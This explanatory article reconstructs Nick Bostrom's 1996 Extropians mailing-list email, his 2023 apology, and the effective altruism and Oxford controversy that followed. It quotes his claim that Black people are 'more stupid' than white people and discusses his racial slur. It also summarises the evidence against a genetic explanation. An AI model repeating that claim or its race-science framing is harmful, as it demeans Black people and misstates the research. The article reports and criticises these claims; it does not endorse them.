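# Nick Bostrom's 1996 Extropians email, his 2023 apology and the controversy that followed

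## The 1996 email and the mailing list it was sent to

On 9 January 2023 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published on his website an email he had written as a student in 1996 and apologized for it. The email contains a racial slur and the claim that Black people are "more stupid" than white people. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom wrote that he had heard somebody was searching the archives of an old mailing list for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to disclose the email himself first.

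By then Bostrom was one of the most famous academic philosophers. The Daily Beast introduced him to its readers through his argument that we might be living in a simulation, and others had read *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on machines smarter than people. Since 2005 he had directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute he founded, which closed in April 2024. Much of its work dealt with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to make it a field of study.

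The field had a committed following in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many effective altruists accept some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and Vice's headline about the email called Bostrom the "father of longtermism". The movement was already under scrutiny after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and its best-known adherent.

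### The Extropians

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement centred on California. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of body and mind. Max More, a philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles from Oxford, and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The email list followed in 1991, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British *Observer* (McClellan, 1995), described the group as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans and the air.

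Nobody moderated the list. In 2023, Bostrom recalled occasional interesting ideas among much that was silly, mistaken or offensive, and said he had contributed to every category. In August 1996 he was a 23-year-old student in London who posted almost daily. On 19 August, Bostrom (1996) posted an odd message answering his own complaint about the list's low standards. He reminded himself that "this is not an academic journal" and likened the transhumanist movement to "a boiling kettle".

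Some of what he posted that month was serious work. In *Re: The Great Filter*, Bostrom (1996) sent detailed comments on a paper by Robin Hanson, another regular on the list, about why the universe looks dead when we might expect life to have spread through it. By 3 September Bostrom was arguing that a single malicious AI, if it were the only full-blown one in the world, could probably annihilate humanity within decades. He later became known for arguments like these, which he posted in the same fortnight as the email that later damaged his reputation.

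### How the thread began

The email was part of an argument about public relations. HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine, was hosting a debate on Extropian ideas called Brain Tennis, with discussion threads open to readers. More was urging list members to join in, and David Musick did. On 20 August a subscriber, Douglas Houts, objected to some lines in which Musick told people that they could keep their limitations if they wished, "but ultimately, they will cost you your existence". Houts thought this sounded threatening and would drive away people who might have been won over. More (1996) agreed that the phrasing would make "mental barriers" go up, and reported that the "cult" accusation had surfaced again on HotWired.

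Musick (1996), in *Re: My offensive post to the Thread in BrainTennis*, replied the next day that the offence was deliberate. He planned to get people worked up, draw out their real concerns, and then post "a few very nice posts" that made the same points gently. He had learned the method from his father, who used it on him. A day later, on 22 August, Musick (1996) qualified this in *Offending People's Minds*. He argued that insulting people closes their minds, but that stating an unfamiliar idea bluntly causes what he called an intellectual offence, which makes people think in order to rebut the idea. The message ends with a call for "a world of thinkers, not a world of believers". Neither message mentions race.

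### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom (1996), *Re: Offending People's Minds*, is a reply of fewer than 250 words. Bostrom opens by saying that he has always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, and that "the more counterintuitive and repugnant a formulation, the more it appeals to me", provided that it is "logically correct". As an example he gives the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and comments, "I like that sentence and think it is true."

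But Bostrom writes that he has lately begun to think he won't get far with most people by talking like that, because they would take him for a "racist". He puts the word in quotation marks and takes it to mean someone who dislikes Black people and thinks it fair to treat them badly. He says that he does neither. This definition requires ill will, so a belief about the intelligence of Black people could not by itself make anyone a racist. Many of his later critics use the word more broadly.

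Next he explains what the sentence means to him. From what he has read, he thinks Black people probably have a lower average IQ than "mankind in general", and he thinks IQ is highly correlated with what people ordinarily mean by "smart" and "stupid". He adds that he "may be wrong about the facts". The explanation does not quite fit the sentence, which compared Black people with white people and made no reference to averages or probability. The email does not show whether Bostrom attributed the supposed difference to genes, schooling, poverty or anything else.

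He continues that most people seem to treat the sentence as synonymous with another, which he writes out. That second sentence declares hatred for Black people, contains the N-word and ends in four exclamation marks. The slur occurs nowhere else in the email.

Bostrom closes with advice to Musick. He says that he and many others on the list would appreciate "the provocativness of unabashed objectivity", but that it may work less well on people "out there". He calls it laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", so long as the speaker is ready to "suffer some personal damage". Defenders have a point when they describe the email as a warning against provocative talk, but the warning is about tactics, and Bostrom still praises the practice. The harm he has in mind falls on the speaker, and he does not consider how a Black reader of the list might feel.

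### The claim, the wording and the slur

People who quarrel over the email are often talking about different parts of it.

Bostrom's claim about average IQ is empirical, and he cited no source for it. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve* had set off a furious public argument about race and intelligence in 1994, and in 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association reported on the state of the research. An anonymous commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* quotes the report at length. The task force found that Black Americans had long scored about 15 points below white Americans on average, that the gap might be narrowing, that nobody knew the cause, and that there was no support for a genetic explanation. The commenter concludes that Bostrom was repeating a mainstream view. That is fair for the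 gap in American test averages, but Bostrom's claim covered Black people everywhere, and he moved from test scores to stupidity using a correlation he only asserted.

The wording is a separate issue from the claim about averages, since a person could believe the claim without phrasing it that way. "Stupid" expresses contempt as well as low ability, and "Blacks are", without "on average", makes it easy to read the sentence as being about all Black people. Bostrom had also said that he enjoyed the sentence, and that he enjoyed such sentences more the more repugnant they were. Another participant in the same EA Forum discussion argued that this enjoyment is what makes the email so toxic, because it rules out the charitable reading that he believed something unwelcome and regretted it.

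Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and Bostrom was mentioning the slur. He attributed it to an imagined hater to say that he was not such a person, which is different from calling anybody by it. He still chose to write it, when "I hate Black people" would have made the same point about what listeners hear.

### The replies

In the archive, Bostrom's email is dated 9:53 a.m. US Mountain time on 24 August, about 19 hours after the earliest reply to it, which is dated the afternoon of 23 August. The most likely explanation is that Bostrom's computer clock was running ahead.

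That reply came from Sarah Marr, who challenged the word "objective". Marr (1996) asked how anyone could speak with uncompromising objectivity while setting out to cause repugnance, which is a subjective feeling. She considered "stupid" a highly emotive word and thought it naive to suppose that people could ever take it as part of a neutral statement, when most would of course hear hatred. She argued that objectivity depends as much on how one communicates as on what one says, so Bostrom was failing by his own standard. Her message ends with a warning of "possible collateral damage to Extropianism as a whole". She was referring to Musick's post on Brain Tennis, though later readers could easily take the warning as her verdict on Bostrom's sentence.

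Marr wrote separately to Musick, and her argument there applies to both men. She reasoned that people who can treat an offensive remark as an intellectual challenge would have listened to a sound argument anyway, so there is no need to offend them. Everyone else, she thought, would react emotionally and stop listening. She allowed that a few people might fall in between, but thought that a clear and inoffensive argument would win them over too, and that the damage elsewhere would outweigh any gain from offending them.

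Fred Moulton came closest to challenging the content. Moulton (1996) wrote that offering the sentence as an example of a "truth" was "at best confusing and at worst very". The line breaks off there in the archived copy. He suggested that people who want examples of offensive truths might pick ones about themselves, with "more rigor and less ambiguity".

### Bostrom's follow-ups

In a message dated 25 August, which Marr quotes in her answer, Bostrom agreed that "stupid" is emotive but suggested that people use the word as though it were neutral, so that in time its emotive charge "might wear off". Marr replied that gay people had managed to reclaim "queer" because they used it about themselves. People who considered themselves stupid might conceivably do the same for "stupid", she wrote, but others could not do it for them, and an attempt would sound like sentences that begin "I'm not homophobic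 but...".

He tried again the next day. In lines that Marr quotes, he wrote that there was perhaps more hope for the whole sentence than for the single word, and that an educator might get many people to see the difference between his examples about stupidity and hatred. Marr saw no reason why an educator would want to. She said that linking the two sentences was "perfectly reasonable" as long as "stupid" kept its negative connotations.

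Another subscriber, Sunah Cherwin, had pointed out that Bostrom could simply choose a more precise word. Bostrom (1996) conceded that "a dry technical vocabulary" existed but said his reluctance to use it came from feeling. He complained that emotionally contaminated words take the place of arguments in public and private debate, and said he would hate to pay tribute to that practice "by giving up the most expressive part of my language". Defending the vocabulary for its expressiveness fits badly with the original email, where he had praised the sentence for its objectivity, and is close to what Marr had accused him of.

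The last follow-up, dated 30 August, is known from a reply by Eric Watt Forste. Bostrom asked his correspondent to consider a group made up of the two of them and every human with an IQ below 85. They could admit that this group is stupid without feeling any worse. He added in a parenthesis that the correspondent had perhaps taken "Blacks are..." to mean "All blacks are...". The example correctly shows that a group's low average doesn't establish how intelligent any one member is. But Bostrom invented the group for the example, and nobody has ever been despised for belonging to it, whereas Black people, the subject of the sentence he was defending, have been despised for being Black. Forste (1996) called the parenthesis "precisely the point at issue" and wrote that anyone who insists on speaking in ways that are easily misunderstood will get trouble. Freeing such statistical statements from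 their emotional baggage would require speaking "very, very carefully at all times", and Forste doubted that the benefits would justify it.

### The apology of 1996

According to his 2023 statement, Bostrom "immediately apologized for writing it at the time, within 24 hours". A partial search of the archive has not found that apology, but this does not show that he never made one. Three of the four follow-ups were found only as fragments quoted in other people's replies, so an apology could have been in the text that Marr or Forste did not quote. He could also have apologized in another message to the list, or privately.

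The timing is also uncertain. By Bostrom's own time stamps, he sent the 25 August message defending "stupid" about twenty-two and a half hours after the email, within the 24 hours in which he says he apologized. If he had corrected his clock in between, the real gap was more than forty hours. He was still defending the sentence in his messages of 26 and 30 August, which fall outside the 24 hours either way. All of this is consistent with a prompt apology for the slur alone. If he also apologized for the sentence, he was defending it again within days.

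## What the 2023 apology said and why it was disputed

Émile Torres, a philosopher who identified as a longtermist until about 2019 and then became one of longtermism's harshest critics, found the email in 2022. Torres was working on a series of articles about longtermism and eugenics, meaning attempts to improve the hereditary traits of a population. Truthdig published the first, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, on 23 January 2023. In it, Torres recalls writing to everyone in the 1996 thread to ask whether the email was authentic. One person confirmed that Bostrom had written it. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher and long-time collaborator of Bostrom's, whom Torres knew from conferences on existential risk. Sandberg suggested that the email was probably genuine and then, "apparently", alerted Bostrom.

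Torres inferred that last step, and Bostrom did not say who had warned him. Bostrom dated his statement 9 January 2023, and on 11 January Sandberg linked to it on Twitter and defended his colleague.

Bostrom explained that he feared someone would extract the most offensive pieces, frame them maliciously and use them in "smear campaigns", and that he wanted to "get ahead of this". Bostrom and Torres agree that a critic had found the email and meant to use it, but they differ about the critic's purpose. Torres reports finding the email by chance and using it only as background in a draft article that was mostly about Bostrom's later writing. Bostrom may not have known that. Torres also thinks the apology did more to alert the public to longtermism than anything Torres might have published about the email.

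### The opening

Bostrom spends three paragraphs on the mailing list and his reasons for publishing before he turns to the email. He writes that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten", and that he wants to clean out his "own closet".

Much of the argument about the apology took place on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main public discussion site. Habiba Banu (2023), a member of the movement, objected in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that Bostrom had dwelt on the age of the email, on what other people had posted and on his fear of a smear. Banu called this cowardly and saw in it "a disappointing lack of ownership of his actions". The person who started the forum discussion *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* thought he was mainly doing "damage control" when he should have been thinking about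 the people he was apologizing to.

One reader answered Banu that the details she disliked were important context. Another said few people make a full admission because some people will use any such admission to attack them. A third defender, in a separate discussion, counted the apology's opening in Bostrom's favour, because a man who cared only about his image would have hidden his motive. This argument has some merit, since he could have published the apology without mentioning the archives. But the only reason he gives for apologizing in 2023 is that he expected someone to expose him.

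### What he repudiated

The apology itself is one paragraph of fewer than 60 words, placed below the email. Bostrom writes that he completely repudiates "this disgusting email", that it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", and that "the invocation of a racial slur was repulsive". He says that he apologized within 24 hours in 1996, and he apologizes again "unreservedly". Evidence from the archive has so far neither confirmed nor refuted his claim about the 1996 apology.

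The word "then" caused the most trouble. In 1996 Bostrom had written that he thought the sentence was true, and a reader responding to Banu called it "frankly ludicrous" for Bostrom to now deny having held the view. He had also kept defending the sentence on the list for days, which makes the denial even harder to accept. A charitable reader might focus on the word "accurately" and take him to mean that the blunt sentence overstated a more cautious belief about averages. But Bostrom had explained that belief in the same email, so on this reading the email as a whole represented his views fairly accurately.

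Bostrom also does not say which of the email's claims he now thinks are false. The slur is the only part of the email he specifically condemns, and The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that he did not explicitly apologize for his comments about IQ. He writes that provocative styles of communication "have a place—but not like this!", but does not explain what he had got wrong. A participant in *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* looked for an explanation of why he no longer enjoyed repugnant ways of putting things and found none.

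Some defenders accepted this description and saw nothing wrong with it. One wrote on the forum that Bostrom had apologized only for his wording because he understood that he had nothing else to apologize for. The anonymous commenter who had quoted the psychologists' report at length in *Brief note* made a more careful argument. They compared the email to walking around town in a swastika to make a point about free speech, which would be reckless and hurtful even if the wearer held none of the views the symbol stands for. For that reason, they thought Bostrom owed a fuller apology for the offence than he gave. But they argued that apologizing for needless offence is different from apologizing for one's actual views, and that a person should not have to pretend to have changed his mind.

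### The age of the email

Sandberg wrote on Twitter that the email did not match the views or behaviour he had seen in 25 years of knowing Bostrom. He is a friend of Bostrom's and was describing the years after the email, so his testimony is evidence of Bostrom's current views but hardly any evidence of what Bostrom believed when he wrote it. Sandberg added that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context".

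People who remembered the 1990s disagreed with Sandberg. Torres quotes one who was a student in Britain at the time and considered the email "just as offensive then as it is now". The 1996 thread is better evidence than memory, because Sarah Marr told Bostrom in her first reply that most people would hear hatred in the sentence, and Bostrom had predicted this himself. Sandberg's point is more convincing for the slur, since people have become stricter about writing the word out even when they only mention it. But Bostrom left it uncensored when he reproduced the email in 2023. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had publicly called longtermism "eugenics under a different name", judged Bostrom's statement and Sandberg's thread worse than the email, because the two men had written them "in preparation for publicity".

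Another defence relied on how much time had passed. One participant in *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* argued that almost everyone has done something at least as bad as sending the email. Bostrom had lived about 278,860 hours as an adult. The participant assumed that in any one hour a person has a one in 32,768 chance of doing something as bad as writing the email, the same as the chance of tossing 15 heads in a row. The chance of getting through all those hours without a lapse would then be about 0.02 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumed hourly chance, which amounts to one lapse every three years and nine months on average. Whether ordinary people do something this bad that often was the point in dispute. Another participant replied that plenty of people get through their youth without making egregiously racist statements.

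One forum writer went further and argued that Bostrom owed nobody an apology, because few people had read the email in 1996 and those who circulated it in 2023 had offended far more people than he had. This is a fair complaint about republishing offensive material, but it does not settle what Bostrom should have written once he believed the email was about to become public, since new readers were then going to see it whatever he did.

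### Inequality and the charities

After the repudiation, Bostrom states what he calls his "actual views". He says it is deeply unfair, and a "huge moral travesty", that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He says he has given many thousands of pounds to charities, much of it to fight this problem. He names six, including the Black Health Alliance, GiveDirectly, the Iodine Global Network and the SCI Foundation.

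Some of these fit his description closely. A lack of iodine in pregnancy can damage a child's brain, and the SCI Foundation works against parasitic worms, which keep children ill and out of school. A defender on the forum cited the donations as a sign that believing in unequal abilities can lead a person to help. Torres was unimpressed, and recalled a professor at a 2017 workshop on existential risk in Sweden who had argued that people in rich countries would feel enough sympathy to give to the global poor only if they accepted that the poor were genetically inferior. The anecdote is enough to establish Torres's point that giving does not clear the giver of racism, but it is not evidence of why Bostrom gave.

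Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported Bostrom as saying that differences in cognitive capacity "are due to" unequal access. His own statement was less definite, since he named unequal access as a cause and left room for others in his next paragraph.

### The genetic question

Bostrom opens that paragraph by asking whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive abilities. He answers that this is not his area of expertise and that he has no particular interest in it. He would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether, "in addition to environmental factors, epigenetic or genetic factors play any role".

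The person who opened the first forum discussion heard a "dog-whistle" here, a remark that sounds innocent to most people but signals something else to sympathizers. Torres concluded that Bostrom probably still believed white people were more intelligent, because he had the chance to deny it and didn't. A contributor to the forum discussion *Do better please* called Bostrom's claim that he lacked expertise "mealy mouthed" and argued that the only acceptable response to race science is to denounce it clearly. In *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student at Oxford, said it terrified her that someone who could have taught her "would casually suggest that my race makes me less intelligent".

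Cinera, a Black forum user who had moved to Britain from Nigeria, defended Bostrom for being honest. Cinera thought slightly better of him after the apology, and was relieved that he had not professed "more socially palatable views that are contrary to those he actually holds". Cinera argued that people whose work is to think about humanity's future have a special duty to report their beliefs accurately, and that a community that punishes them for it will think less well. Other readers agreed that a better apology might have required him to lie. Forum voters supported both sides, and the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists Cinera's post with 156 points and Banu's with 231.

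Another Black participant told Cinera that nobody would praise the integrity of a Holocaust denier, and that the belief in question was just as discredited. Most of the Black people this participant had talked to were deeply hurt. Cinera replied that the post was never meant to represent the views of all Black effective altruists. The two were partly talking about different claims, since there is good evidence for a gap in American test averages but not for the idea that it is innate.

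Cinera and Torres both inferred from the paragraph that Bostrom held an unpopular view. Cinera admired him for not disowning it, while Torres condemned him for the same thing. But Bostrom had declined to state any view. An honest agnostic would write this way, but so might a believer who did not want to lie or confess, and we cannot tell from the wording alone which he was.

A participant in *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* argued that people should be free to say they don't know, and that the case against racism should not depend on every difference between groups being environmental, because that could turn out to be false. No result about group averages would make it acceptable to treat people worse because of their ethnicity. Bostrom could have written this while staying neutral about genes, but the apology does not say it.

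Other forum users worried about the taboo itself. One argued that if people cannot discuss a subject for fear of punishment, they will also fail to understand the problems that disadvantaged groups face. The forum user titotal replied that the question was where such debates should take place. Few people, titotal argued, would spend their free time on a site whose members regularly discuss whether people like them are genetically inferior, and effective altruism would lose them. This dispute was about how to run a forum. Bostrom's paragraph set off much debate about race and intelligence, though he had not asked for one.

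### What researchers had found

Some people with more relevant knowledge had already addressed the question in February 1996, six months before the email, when the American Psychological Association's task force published its findings. The task force found little direct evidence on the genetic explanation of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans, and wrote that "what little there is fails to support the genetic hypothesis". One study had compared German children whose fathers were Black American soldiers with those whose fathers were white, and found no difference in their average scores. Others had used blood groups to estimate how much African ancestry individual Black Americans had, and found no significant correlation with IQ.

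The task force also explained that genes can account for much of the variation in test scores between individuals, as they do at least among white Americans, without accounting for any of the gap between groups. People are often misled into thinking that genes must explain some of the gap. If someone plants half of a mixed handful of seed in a good field and half in a field that lacks key nutrients, the plants within each field will differ in height because of their genes, but the difference between the fields will be entirely due to the soil. The task force thought it was a matter of judgement, which science could not yet settle, whether the lives of Black and white Americans differ enough for the comparison to hold.

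It was known that the environment can produce gaps of this size, because average scores had risen by about three points a decade in many countries, or more than 15 points in 50 years, though nobody could explain the rise. Nor had anyone confirmed an environmental explanation of the gap between Black and white Americans. Poverty did not account for all of it, and explanations based on culture or caste were plausible but had little direct support.

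Nisbett (2012), who updated the review with several colleagues, wrote that it was still "in many ways a good summary of the field". Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence*, accepted that genetic variation can influence cognitive function but called the conclusions about racial differences that some people draw from this "highly dubious".

Geneticists have also challenged the racial categories. In the American Society of Human Genetics' *Statement Regarding Concepts of “Good Genes” and Human Genetics* (2020), the society's president, Anthony Wynshaw-Boris, wrote that genetics shows humans "cannot be divided into biologically distinct subcategories or races", and that no scientific evidence supports claims of superiority based on ancestry. The statement does not discuss test scores. In March 2023, two months after the apology, the US National Academies advised researchers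 to stop using race as a stand-in for genetic ancestry. *Guidance on use of race, ethnicity, and geographic origin* explains that human genetic variation is mostly continuous and that the usual labels capture it badly.

Bostrom did not need expertise to repeat the findings published by January 2023. He could have written that nobody had established the cause of the gap and that the evidence did not support a genetic one. That would have been at least as honest as what he wrote, and it would have told readers where the evidence stood.

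### Why he wrote about eugenics

Bostrom next asks whether he supports eugenics and answers, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He acknowledges the atrocities committed in its name, but says some bioethicists use the word much more broadly, to include the view that parents undergoing IVF should have access to genetic screening. He would favour some uses of such technology and oppose others, and he broadly supports "wide parental choice", including for some enhancements that treat no disease. He also names three of his papers and a book he co-edited. His answer is more than three times as long as the paragraph in which he repudiates the email.

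Cherwell pointed out that the 1996 email does not mention eugenics, and Vice called part of the passage a tangent. titotal compared Bostrom to someone who insults another person's mother about her weight, then writes a long apology noting that her body mass index, like the rest of the family's, is in fact well above average. Even if true, those remarks would hurt the same person again. titotal also asked readers to imagine Bostrom reading his statement aloud to a Black listener and reaching the part about his papers on genetic enhancement.

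A defender replied that Bostrom had worked in bioethics, where "eugenics" has several meanings, and was right to separate them. Torres gives a simpler explanation in an endnote, writing that many people were puzzled by the mention of eugenics. According to Torres, the reason for it was Torres's own forthcoming series, which was going to accuse longtermism of being a form of eugenics. Torres does not say how Bostrom would have learned of this, but if Sandberg or anyone else had told him, he wrote the passage in response to an article that nobody had yet read. That would explain why the passage is there and support the complaint that he was writing with his accusers in mind more than the people he had insulted.

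In a single sentence of his closing paragraph, Bostrom asks for "open-minded and thoughtful engagement" with the ethics of genetic technology rather than "name-calling or sloganeering", calls his email "idiotic and offensive", and apologizes again.

### What a good apology requires

Torres thinks people who apologize should show that they understand why they were wrong and are sincerely sorry, and take concrete steps to put things right. titotal used a similar list: acknowledging the offence, explaining what happened, expressing remorse and offering to make amends.

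The apology is strongest on remorse, at least in its wording. Bostrom writes that he recoils from the email, and Oxford University told him in August 2023, after an investigation, that it considered the apology sincere. Understanding is the weakest part, because he calls the email disgusting without explaining why and never mentions how a Black person might feel reading it. Banu criticized the apology for not acknowledging history. She wrote that American eugenics programmes had sterilized about 60,000 people and that their supporters had presented similar ideas about race and intelligence as science. Bostrom lists past donations but offers no amends.

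titotal put the problem down to a lack of empathy and pointed to the proportions, counting five of the nine paragraphs as an account of Bostrom's current views. Four is nearer the mark, but those four are together about eight times as long as the paragraph that contains the apology itself. A reader answered that rules like these suit private relationships, where the injured person can accept or refuse an offer of amends. In public, the same offer can look like a cynical bid for good publicity. The same reader suspected that social media makes people apologize too fast to do it well. Bostrom did write in a hurry, or at least his typing errors suggest so, though nothing stopped him from publishing a fuller statement later.

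According to Torres, Bostrom added a remark to his website that the world sometimes seems to him "a conspiracy to distract us from what's important", at times by buzzing around our ears "like a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres thought the mosquitos referred to Bostrom's critics, but acknowledged that this was only a personal impression.

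## How the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford University responded

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and the EA Forum, responded on 12 January 2023, the day after Sandberg linked to the apology on Twitter. Its head of communications, Shakeel Hashim, posted a four-sentence statement on the forum. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023) opens by describing the view that "all people count equally" as a core belief of effective altruism. In it, CEA condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and rejected both his racist language and his "callous discussion" of ideas that have harmed Black people.

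CEA shared a building with Bostrom's institute, FHI, when it criticized him. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history published in November 2024, FHI had moved into the Oxford office building after the worst of the pandemic, and several like-minded charities also had offices there.

### The revolt on the forum

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers, wrote that few things CEA had produced had made him feel so badly represented. He could not tell whether CEA was condemning the email or the apology, neither of which it had linked to, and he suspected that it was being vague on purpose. Condemning the apology would have angered effective altruists who, like Habryka, found it reasonable, while openly sparing it would have angered those who thought Bostrom had not rejected racism clearly enough. Habryka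 also doubted that organizations can have beliefs, and thought that people at CEA who wanted to condemn Bostrom should do so in their own names.

Chris Leong complained of "perfect PR speak" and wanted a message that sounded as though a person had written it. Others answered that effective altruists were not the intended audience, and that neutral outsiders might want something official. Two participants objected that CEA had not mentioned the email's age, and one added that Bostrom claimed to have apologized in 1996. Someone then linked to what they took to be that apology, and another reader thought it embarrassing for Bostrom to count it as one, but neither quoted from it.

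A participant called Sabs accused CEA of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague" and thought it should have kept quiet, at least for a while. Jason, another regular, replied that trust does not require people to stay silent about a leader's bad behaviour, and that leaders should expect more scrutiny than others.

Some readers were grateful, including britomart, who gave to GiveDirectly but did not belong to the movement. britomart was relieved that an effective altruist institution had spoken up and would have taken silence as approval. Robert Moore found this reaction hard to understand. He thought the hundreds of millions of dollars that effective altruists had spent, mostly in Africa, should count for more than one man's old email, and that a paragraph of public relations would not comfort anyone who still believed the movement was racist. britomart answered that a person can think Black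 people less intelligent and still send aid to Africa. This is a good answer to Moore's point about money, and britomart's own relief was a counterexample to his point about comfort.

### Whether all people count equally

Habryka's main objection was philosophical: in almost ten years in the movement, he wrote, he had never heard anyone seriously argue that all people count equally. Effective altruists often measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count extra years of life, adjusted for how healthy those years are. On this measure, saving a young person usually does more good than saving an old one. Effective altruists also discuss imaginary beings who get far more happiness than we do from the same resources, and artificial minds that might matter more or less than ours.

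Habryka thought he and other effective altruists give people roughly equal weight because human minds are in fact roughly alike. If human populations did differ greatly in the relevant ways, he wrote, no deep commitment would keep the movement from reaching "uncomfortable conclusions". He expected the real variation to be small and not to follow racist lines. But he thought CEA could not honestly give the reassurance it was offering.

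Amber Dawn replied that she did consider the belief foundational, and took it to mean that one person's wellbeing is not more important than another's. A British nationalist rejects this by preferring a small benefit to British people over a large one to foreigners. People who use QALYs do not reject it, because they are counting the years lost, and a young person who dies loses more years than an old one. Similarly, someone who gives to the poor rather than the rich does so because the poor gain more from the money, not because they think rich people matter less.

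Devin Kalish similarly argued that anyone who talks about equality has to mean equality in some particular respect. Giving a beggar and a billionaire a hundred dollars each, for example, treats them equally in money but very unequally in wellbeing. Kalish thought most effective altruists would have understood this if CEA had been writing about anything else, and suspected that Habryka's comment was popular because CEA had criticized one of the movement's heroes.

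CEA had linked the phrase to a page explaining that it aims to give everyone's interests equal weight, "no matter where or when they live", so Dawn had understood the phrase as CEA meant it. Habryka countered that most people give an ape less moral weight than a human, and that no clear line separates humans from their evolutionary ancestors. He concluded that genetic differences can affect how much a creature matters, and he saw no principle that would rule this out among humans.

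He is right that weighing equal interests equally does not settle whether everyone's interests are equally large. But Bostrom's email was about IQ, and a low IQ score is no sign that a person suffers less or has less to lose. Even if Bostrom's claim were true, it would give nobody a lower moral weight under Dawn's principle. The principle is therefore also an odd opening for CEA's paragraph, because Bostrom had not denied it.

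Habryka's comment reached 177 points and Dawn's 187. CEA's paragraph had 5 points in one archived copy of the discussion and 12 on the EA Forum's later list, although it drew 155 comments. The forum subtracts votes against from votes in favour and gives some users' votes more weight, so these scores don't show how many people voted each way. A reader could also have voted for both Habryka's and Dawn's comments. The scores still suggest that readers were divided, and CEA's paragraph probably scored so low because votes for and against it nearly cancelled out.

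### Hashim's reply

On 20 January, eight days after the post, Hashim apologized for parts of it. CEA had written the text as a short quotation for journalists who asked for comment, and he now thought posting it on the forum was a mistake. He was still glad CEA had said something, and reported that many members were too. But he wished he had written with "more precision and nuance".

Hashim confirmed that CEA was reacting to the 1996 email and said he had not considered that readers might be unsure of this. If that is true, Habryka was wrong to suspect that the vagueness was deliberate. Hashim also acknowledged that the opening sentence could suggest that Bostrom thought some people counted for less. He wrote that CEA had not meant that, and had included the sentence because it feared that people who read the email would conclude that effective altruism was racist. He agreed with Dawn's reading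 of the sentence. CEA edited the linked introductory essay to make that meaning clearer and to present its principles as "core hypotheses" open to revision.

Hashim agreed with critics that CEA and others in the movement cared too much about public relations, and wrote that it is almost always more important to say truthfully what you believe, with care and compassion. One reader asked how this fitted with a CEA media policy that the reader said barred employees from commenting on controversial issues without permission. Hashim's reply had 85 points in the archived copy, far more than the original paragraph. Hashim clarified which document CEA had condemned but did not say what CEA thought of the apology.

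### Moderating the argument

The forum's moderators tried to keep the discussion civil and in one place. Lizka, one of the moderators, wrote in a note beneath the Centre for Effective Altruism's paragraph that many of them had found the material difficult to read, and that this made the forum's rules harder to follow but also more important. Lizka also opened a single thread for discussing the email and the apology.

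The thread attracted 211 comments, more than any other post about the affair, but nearly three quarters of the comments were on other posts. The EA Forum lists ten posts under the heading "Bostrom apology", with about 760 comments in total.

### The call for Bostrom to step down

On 4 March an anonymous writer proposed on the forum that Bostrom step down as director of FHI but remain at Oxford as a professor and senior researcher. The writer praised his research and denied wanting to "cancel" him. Most of the criticism was about his management, starting well before the apology. The writer claimed that Bostrom had micromanaged his staff and gone through between five and ten administrators in a decade. The writer also claimed that he had neglected relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI belonged to, and that the faculty had responded with a hiring freeze.

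The writer considered the apology further evidence of poor judgement. Bostrom seemed not to have shown it to anybody before publishing it, though a colleague or press officer would surely have warned him about the uncensored slur and the passage on eugenics. The writer added that the apology had strained FHI's relations with the university, funders, partner organizations and its own staff, and that a biosecurity researcher had recently resigned over the director's "careless attitude" to social justice and basic decency.

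The writer cited CEA's condemnation and the reactions of two other existential risk research centres as evidence about partner organizations. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had published a statement on race and intelligence. The acting director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had written on Twitter that Bostrom should have used the apology for "a clear and unequivocal disavowal" of race science.

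Defenders replied that FHI existed to produce important research, that Bostrom was the main reason it had done so, and that nobody had shown a successor would do better. A former colleague who worked closely with him from 2011 to 2015 thought the stubbornness that made Bostrom difficult had also protected FHI from pressure to become an ordinary academic department. Another participant had once thought Bostrom should resign but now wanted him to stay, arguing that removing him would teach original thinkers that they could lose their jobs whenever it was politically convenient. The same participant pointed out that CEA had partly apologized for its condemnation, and that the anonymous writer had no evidence that funders would withdraw.

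Critics thought this missed the point, since Bostrom would keep a secure and prestigious job whether or not he ran the institute. They compared FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and could still hire. One participant said everyone they knew who had recently worked at FHI wanted Bostrom to step down. But a research scholar at FHI from 2018 to 2020 had never heard a colleague suggest it at that time.

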